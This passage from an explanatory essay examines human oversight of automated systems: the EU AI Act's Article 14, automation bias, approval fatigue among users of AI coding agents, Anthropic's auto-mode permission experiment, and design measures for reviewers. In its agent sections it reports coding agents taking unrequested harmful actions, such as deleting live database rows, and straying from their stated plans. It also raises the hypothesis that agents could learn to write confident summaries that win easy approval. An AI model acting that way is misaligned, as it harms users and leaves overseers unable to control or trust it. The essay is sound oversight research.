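They also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A software company doesn't decide, for example, how many applications a loan officer handles in a day. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but it has no specific duty concerning automation bias.

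Enforcing that duty will also be difficult, because a regulator often can't tell whether the overseer made a mistake. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for complying with the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, to give providers more definite guidance.

### Two people for one identification

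Article 14 has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, including uses where a false match could lead to an arrest.

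A second person helps less if both people find the same faces confusing. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9 per cent. But suppose a fifth of the false matches look so much like the wanted person that everyone confirms them, and each reviewer confirms 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each still confirms 30 per cent overall, but the share that both confirm is

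0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21, or 21 per cent.

Facial recognition software picks out similar faces, so many of its errors are probably lookalikes. Both reviewers also know that the software has flagged a match. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

The reviewers may influence each other too. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person reviews another's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other decided. It expects a parallel check to reduce bias from the first judgment. Article 14's word "separately" suggests a parallel check, but the article doesn't expressly forbid showing the second reviewer the first one's answer. Skitka's pairs, who worked together, did no better than individuals. Even parallel reviewers see the same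 images, so a second reviewer would add more if she had different evidence, such as a record of where the suspect was that day.

### When Article 14 applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
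| High-risk because of its use, such as credit scoring or asylum | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as a regulated product or its safety component | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

As of October 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The exemption for existing systems also covers new copies of a model already on the market. A bank could install a credit-scoring system in 2029 that is exempt from Article 14, if the provider had first sold that model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design.

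### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all these policies share two flaws.

One problem with policies that rely on human oversight is that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Policies that call for meaningful oversight generally require that overseers be free to override the system, understand it and weigh other information. Green cites evidence against relying on any of these. American judges can already override programs that assess defendants' risk, but they often do so to detain people whom the program recommends releasing. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation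 bias persists after training.

The other flaw is that if the overseer provides little protection, requiring one makes a bad system look acceptable. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld a sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that a program can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, and that if the court didn't trust COMPAS to do that, it should have questioned whether judges should see its predictions at all.

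Green's first claim is too general. He himself mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a program's errors. The later analysis of 106 experiments suggests that people are most likely to fail as overseers when the system usually outperforms them, and agencies often want a system for that reason.

This variation supports his proposal to make agencies test oversight before they rely on it. An agency would first have to write a justification for using the algorithm, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. Until an agency proved otherwise, everyone would assume that human oversight doesn't work.

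Getting the evidence could be difficult. If a system is wrong in one case in 100, an agency needs about 5,000 cases with known answers to see how its staff handle 50 errors, unless it plants errors. Experts may not agree on the right answer for a decision about bail or sentencing. Green accepts that experiments can't settle everything, and wants agencies to keep monitoring overseers after a system is in use.

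### What a person adds besides accuracy

Most of Green's evidence concerns whether people improve a system's decisions, but there are other reasons to involve them. One is to give those affected a way to contest a decision. Suppose the bank's software has confused a loan applicant with someone of the same name. The loan officer sees the same faulty record, so she is unlikely to notice the mistake. The applicant knows the debts aren't hers and can explain this to a person with authority to change the decision.

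Contested decisions are also better cases for a human to check. If 2 per cent of all refusals are wrong but 20 per cent of contested refusals are, a reviewer is ten times as likely to find an error in a contested refusal as in one picked at random. The person who complains often supplies independent evidence that the reviewer would not have in a routine check.

A person can also take responsibility for a decision by giving reasons for it and, if necessary, answering for it in court. She can stop a system that has started to repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, which may be valuable even if she doesn't make individual decisions more accurate.

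Green partly answers the argument about contesting decisions by pointing out that many people don't know they can ask for a review or can't afford to pursue one, and that the decision may already have harmed them by the time they succeed. The argument also gives little support to routine approval, because a bank can have an appeals office, a senior manager who answers for the system and staff who can switch it off without asking an officer to approve every refusal. Appeals, accountability and the ability to switch a system off are good reasons to keep people in charge of automated systems, but they don't make the officer's approval an effective check.

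### What overseers need

The EDPS paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about automated systems and their overseers. Four of them, with the cases it uses to illustrate them, are:

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody, but frequently followed a program's prediction of reoffending |
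| Overseers have adequate means to override a system | Polish job-centre advisers could override a program that sorted the unemployed, but were overworked, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate |
| Overseers will try to prevent harm | Australian officials issued automated welfare-debt notices without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume |

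Other assumptions are that systems will hand over control in unusual situations and that good oversight can make up for a defective system. The cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does.

The EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time, clear interfaces, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and freedom to override the system without fear of punishment. It also recommends regular outside audits and ways for affected people to complain. It recommends explanations too, but acknowledges that they can increase overreliance as well as reduce it.

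Some of these measures would not help an overseer whose employer puts other goals before fairness. The EDPS cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A loan officer with plenty of time and an excellent interface may still approve unfair refusals if her manager rewards her for avoiding bad debts.

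The EDPS agrees with Green that human oversight can't repair a fundamentally flawed system and that institutions should review systems publicly before anyone uses them.

### Blame without control

An overseer who can't prevent an error may still be blamed for it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the overseer protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. The underlying problem, described in earlier sections, is that the overseer has responsibility without matching authority.

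Green argues that oversight rules let an agency praise an algorithm when it works and blame its operator when it doesn't. He gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use or sell the system.

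The detective did have some control, however, since the police could have investigated more thoroughly before arresting anyone, as Green accepts. Blaming the chief for adopting the system doesn't excuse that failure. The Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides would be a clearer case of people blamed for something they couldn't control, if anyone held them responsible for the program's classifications.

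An investigator can judge whether blame is fair by asking whether the overseer had access to evidence of the error, time to examine it and permission to act on it. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on individual overseers, but this doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a loan officer who approved a mistaken refusal. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, investigators ask why the system produced more alerts than its operator could handle, as well as why the operator missed one.

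## People who approve the actions of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Most people who oversee AI agents took on the role by starting to use one, whereas a loan officer who reviews software's recommendations has that review in her job description. Users become overseers whenever an agent stops to request their permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the website Stack Overflow in which 31 per cent of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59 per cent did in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

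### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt is a message asking the user to allow or refuse an action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally showed one before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Some only ask whether to allow "this action". Even the command may not reveal what will happen to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 problem reports the paper examines, uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and 80 involved users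 who had let the agent act without asking.

To judge the request to delete "cache_old", the programmer needs to know what is in the folder and what uses it. She also has to decide whether the deletion falls within what she asked for, which can be difficult even when the facts are clear. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 possible changes in simulated office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no majority for either yes or no. The programmer knows her own intentions better than the volunteers could know an invented user's, but she is in the middle of other work.

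*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from the approval. A programmer supervising her own agent can't meet that condition, because she is both its user and its overseer.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. Mitchell and colleagues explain it partly by the fact that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. People also handle routine decisions quickly and automatically, and find it hard to switch to slow, deliberate reasoning in the middle of a task.

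They also apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer's approvals may also affect later versions of her agent. If developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, a tired user's quick approval counts as much as a careful user's. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, although nobody intended this.

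This account combines a loss of attention over an hour with a loss of skill over months or years. A break might restore attention but not skill. The evidence for lost skill comes partly from users' own reports and from studies such as the Polish colonoscopy study, which could not show that AI was the cause. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened.

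*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that users ration their attention. Of the 107 software practitioners asked how they handled permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent to unexpected requests. Reading other requests less carefully is a sensible way to save effort as long as users can recognise the dangerous ones at a glance.

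Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code before using it may not reveal other things the agent has done, such as deleting a folder.

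Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who click without reading may not realise how often they do it.

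In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied heavily on the agent's plan, which they treated as an accurate guide to what it had done. One said that he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Others relied on passing tests or a quick look through the changes.

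The plan is a good guide only if the agent follows it, and another developer said that agents sometimes "go on a tangent". Even an agent that follows its plan can do damage if the plan is vague. The programmer might sensibly approve "remove old cache files" and never learn that one of the folders holds invoices. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as a necessary adaptation when there is more work than anyone could check, not laziness. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who hand over longer ones may have to work differently.

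### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment comparing people with *auto mode*, a setting that replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the setting. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a language model judges the riskier ones. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

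In the invoice example, this version would receive the programmer's request for more space and the command to delete "cache_old", but not the contents of the settings file. It might still block the command, because she had never mentioned the folder and a deletion can be impossible to undo.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

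The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same.

Approval fatigue would produce a fall like this, and the fall is larger than any change in the Berlin experiments, where students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

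Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 3 per cent, which is roughly how often Claude Code's users refuse any prompt, their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 0.8, close to the 0.6 of the trusting reviewer in the example at the start. In an earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Combined with the 89 per cent, that gives a *d′* of about 3.9. These figures are rough and come from different tests, but they suggest that auto mode was much better than the testers at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, not just stricter.

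People did far better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action individually blocked about 60 per cent of these seven actions. A different automated reviewer blocked about 54 per cent, but each group had fewer than 40 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

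Yan's participants had a much easier job in one respect, because more than a third of the actions they saw were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of prompts. Yan also described each action in plain language. The 13.6 per cent therefore depends on the prompts and how rare the danger was, as well as on the people.

By the checking rule, the testers also had little reason to check, because they were working in someone else's test environment and had no files to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made some of them more careful, but they could easily have thought the vendor wanted finished code. The programmer has more to lose, so she might catch more than 13.6 per cent.

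### What a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

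The testers blocked 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught, but only six of the 116 that it let through, or about 5 per cent. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone.

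The experiment did not test a person who reviews commands after auto mode has, so it does not show that such a person would be useless. The testers didn't know what auto mode had decided, and they answered prompts about harmless commands throughout the session. How much a person could add depends on which commands she sees.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the machine blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If the programmer has to approve everything the machine lets through, only about one in 9,000 of those commands will be dangerous. She would have even less reason to read them than the testers had, and might well catch less than 5 per cent of the dangerous ones.

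If the person approving commands sees only those the machine has blocked, she gets about five requests for every 1,000 commands, and nearly one in five is dangerous. She has time and good reason to investigate each request. She can release harmless commands that the machine blocked by mistake, but she can't catch dangerous ones that it let through, because she never sees them. She could also approve a command that the machine was right to block. The testers approved 85 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, though they might have been more careful if a warning had told them about the block.

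The figure of 5 per cent is also uncertain. It is based on only six refusals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two commands that looked innocent, and other commands might have given a different result.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

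Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. This may be true, since plans arrive less often than permission requests and explain what the agent intends to do. Users may also read a plan before turning to other work.

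But people may reject more plans because more plans need changing. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong proposals of any kind and needlessly rejects 2 per cent of the right ones. If one command in 100 is wrong, she will reject

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent of commands.

If 42 plans in 100 need changing, she will reject

0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.02 ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent of plans.

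The same reviewer, taking the same care, would produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of writing it. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers build plans with agents to expose wrong assumptions and missing details before any work begins. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also went through several drafts. If the programmer sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version, she has rejected two thirds of the plans she saw, but she may have found nothing dangerous in them and just preferred a different design.

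People probably also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult, so the two percentages may come from different kinds of work. To find out whether people review plans better than commands, researchers would have to plant comparable errors in both and count how many of each reviewers caught. Even if people do review plans better, approving a plan would not replace checking commands, because the agent could carry out a good plan badly.

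### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, counted as serious.

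Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those in which users approved actions manually contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These were real projects, so users had something to lose, but the comparison has weaknesses.

The sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would lead to more serious harm no matter who reviewed it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual review for work that touches other teams.

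The percentages also cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm, and the systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total and 381 manual ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent, although both modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, but the systems could flag auto mode sessions more often because the agent works for longer without stopping. The flagged sessions could also understate auto mode's advantage. Comparing the safety of the two modes requires the rate of harm among all sessions, or per task completed.

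The grading is also uncertain, because the model may have misjudged what the user wanted, and the three volunteers often disagreed about that. Users may not have seen the harmful command, even in manual mode. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm may therefore have come from actions that nobody reviewed, rather than from people approving actions they should have refused.

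Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Auto mode would add a check for the people running those sessions. It would make much less difference to someone who already reads every command, and could make her less safe.

### Anthropic's evidence and its interests

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that people can safely leave it to work alone. It says teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). This interest doesn't make the experiment wrong, and planting a known error is a much better method than counting approvals. But the company chose the commands, the kind of prompt and the working conditions, all of which could affect the result.

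The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the machine to catch. In the earlier test, Anthropic tried auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan cites an independent test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission.

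Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

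The large gap in the experiment is good evidence that auto mode is safer than a person who clicks through prompts without much thought, but weak evidence that it is safer than a developer who reviews a few important actions in her own project.

### The new default and the case for better human review

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except for users who had chosen another setting. At first it remained optional for large companies. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for the same three plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

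The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that a business runs on). People missed most of the dangerous commands in an experiment, but reviewing two important changes a day is very different from answering a fiftieth prompt. The advice is harder to follow when the danger isn't obvious. The programmer would have to realise that deleting a folder called "cache_old" was a high-stakes change before she thought of reviewing it, and under the new default the agent might not ask for approval.

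Mitchell and colleagues conclude from people's poor performance that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents, and should build systems that help people think before they approve. They also want employers to protect overseers' attention and skills, for example with breaks and regular practice without AI. They recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review.

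They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while several steps of a plan are under way. They agree that clearer explanations would help, but argue that a tired person may not read them.

Their case would be stronger with an experiment showing that such changes work for people who supervise agents. But Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute it, because the testers used ordinary permission prompts. A fairer test would plant the same errors in the tasks of three groups of developers. One group would get the usual prompts, another would get auto mode, and the third would get fewer prompts, each explaining what the command would do.

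## Designing oversight around human error

Training helped Skitka's students a little, and imposed accountability did not measurably help the pilots. Designers can also change the task, but the right change depends on which error they want to prevent. Some measures that stop people from following bad advice make them more likely to miss a problem, and almost all such measures take up the overseer's time.

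### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees a machine's answer first may treat it as a starting point and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Many public agencies work in this order. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, see its assessment and then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that the officials disagree with the program only 3.2 per cent of the time.

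An official who has to record her own judgment before seeing the program's has a reason to look again if the two disagree. Agudo and colleagues tested this order in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. They also saw an assessment from a supposed AI system, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment.

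Advice can't affect a judgment people make before seeing it, however, so it matters more whether they keep that judgment afterwards. The doctors in Goddard's study all answered before seeing the advice, but when the advice was wrong, they still changed about a third of the answers they had gotten right.

The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

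Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. These participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
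|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking a button, so the benefit may have come from the interruption rather than from committing to an answer.

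The forcing designs also did not improve the overall score. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67 per cent with a forcing design. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points on the questions the AI gets wrong and lowers it by five on the rest, so it improves the overall score only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more reliable AI if its rare errors do serious harm.

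Forcing designs also take time. A 30-second wait before each of 400 requests would add more than three hours to a programmer's day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

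Overreliance also depends on the kind of question users must answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI first set out its plan. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably choose the less effective one.

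When an agent proposes deleting a folder called "cache_old", the programmer supervising it can't say whether she would delete the folder before she knows about the proposal. But the approval screen could ask her what the plan assumes about the folder. She could easily answer that nothing else uses it, which tells her what to check.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help an overseer find an error, or it can make the recommendation more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A route through a maze, for example, takes a long time to find but only seconds to check.

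The EDPS cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues finding that people valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and they had something to gain from a right answer. This fits the rule that a check is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*. A good explanation lowers *C*, the effort of checking, and an incentive raises *L*, the person's own loss.

Suppose the agent tells the programmer that "cache_old" is safe to delete because nothing uses it. To check this, she would have to search the whole project, which is the work she gave the agent. If the agent instead lists the three programs that mention the folder and links to the relevant lines, she can check each in a few seconds, though she still can't tell from the list whether the agent missed a fourth.

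The same weakness affected the meal experiment. The explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so to catch a missed ingredient, such as bread, people had to notice that it was not on the list, and only 8 per cent of their answers were right.

Explanations may also have opposite effects on the same doctor. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations led clinicians to think longer when they disagreed with a model, but cites other evidence that explanations can make serious errors harder to detect. A hospital therefore needs to test explanations with wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Asking doctors whether the explanations are clear would not reveal whether they make errors harder to detect.

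### Showing contrary evidence or hiding the advice

A designer can also put the evidence against a recommendation next to it. The students in Skitka's study had the gauges on the same screen as the aid's messages and still followed most of its wrong directives, so a better approval screen would also state the conflict: "The billing program is set to store invoices in this folder."

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to displays that show contrary evidence beside a recommendation. In a related test with AI models as reviewers, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that printing the line of code that contradicted a false claim did not help a model, but telling it explicitly that the code contradicted the claim did. These displays also require a program to search for the contrary evidence. If the program fails to find evidence that exists, the empty space beside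 the recommendation will wrongly reassure the overseer.

Another approach is to hide advice that is probably wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it.

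For the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians working without it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time. Seeing its wrong predictions lowered this to 50 per cent. In a second group, the AI withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left conditions that needed treatment untreated more often than they had without AI.

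Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient was free of the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. Hiding advice therefore reduced one kind of error but increased another, and in these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

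### Searching cases that the aid did not flag

A reviewer can look for omission errors by examining cases in which the aid raised no alarm. This works best if the reviewer doesn't know what the aid concluded, because the students in Skitka's study noticed far more when they had no aid.

Checking a random sample of the cases an automated aid did not flag works better for measuring errors than for preventing them. A reviewer who examines 5 per cent of the unflagged cases can find at most about 5 per cent of the problems in them. Small samples are also poor at detecting rare problems. If the aid has missed a problem in one unflagged case in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The reviewer would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

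The EDPS adds that reviewers often examine a sample of cases after the decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases they don't select get no protection. It recommends selecting more high-risk and uncertain cases. This catches more errors for the same effort, but the organisation must then correct for the uneven selection when it estimates the aid's overall miss rate. The organisation must also review some cases chosen at random, because the aid may assign high confidence to cases it gets wrong.

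### Planted test cases and rare targets

Airport security screeners look for weapons that almost never appear, which makes them easier to miss when they do. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated luggage images for tools. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. In signal detection theory, this means their willingness to say "yes" falls, while their ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes much less. Urging them to say "yes" more often would therefore produce more false alarms as well as more catches.

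Many airports use software called Threat Image Projection to insert false threats into screeners' normal work. According to the EDPS, it adds realistic images of threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. As a result, screeners see threats more often, and the employer can measure what share they catch. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive but gives no figures to support the claim.

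In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This suggests that planted cases could improve a screener's work as well as measure it, though the laboratory volunteers looked at far fewer images than a screener does in a career.

The same method could work for approving an agent's commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the programmer answers 400 requests a day. If her employer plants four dangerous commands among them each day, the share of requests she should reject rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. If she catches 48 of the 80 commands planted over 20 working days, her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take 11 percentage points.

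An employer that tests a reviewer by planting faulty commands among the real ones has to make sure they can't do damage if she approves them. It also has to vary the commands, or she will learn to recognise the tests. Planted errors that are more obvious than real ones will make her look better at catching errors than she is. She may also spend several minutes investigating each one.

### Periods of manual work

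Temporarily returning an automated task to a person can restore her attention to it. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with the three-task flight simulation described earlier. For the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were poor at noticing its failures. Some participants then monitored the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose automation had run throughout.

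This is good evidence for a short-term effect on attention, but it doesn't show that occasional practice preserves a doctor's skill over several years. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice to preserve skill, and they want employers to rotate overseers between assisted and unassisted work.

When staff work without the machine, the organisation temporarily loses the machine's benefits. If AI helps a hospital's doctors find a growth in 30 per cent of patients instead of 25, every 100 examinations without it will leave about five more patients with an undetected growth. Using a simulator or old scans avoids this harm, but doctors may try less hard when no patient is involved.

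### Preventing wrong interventions

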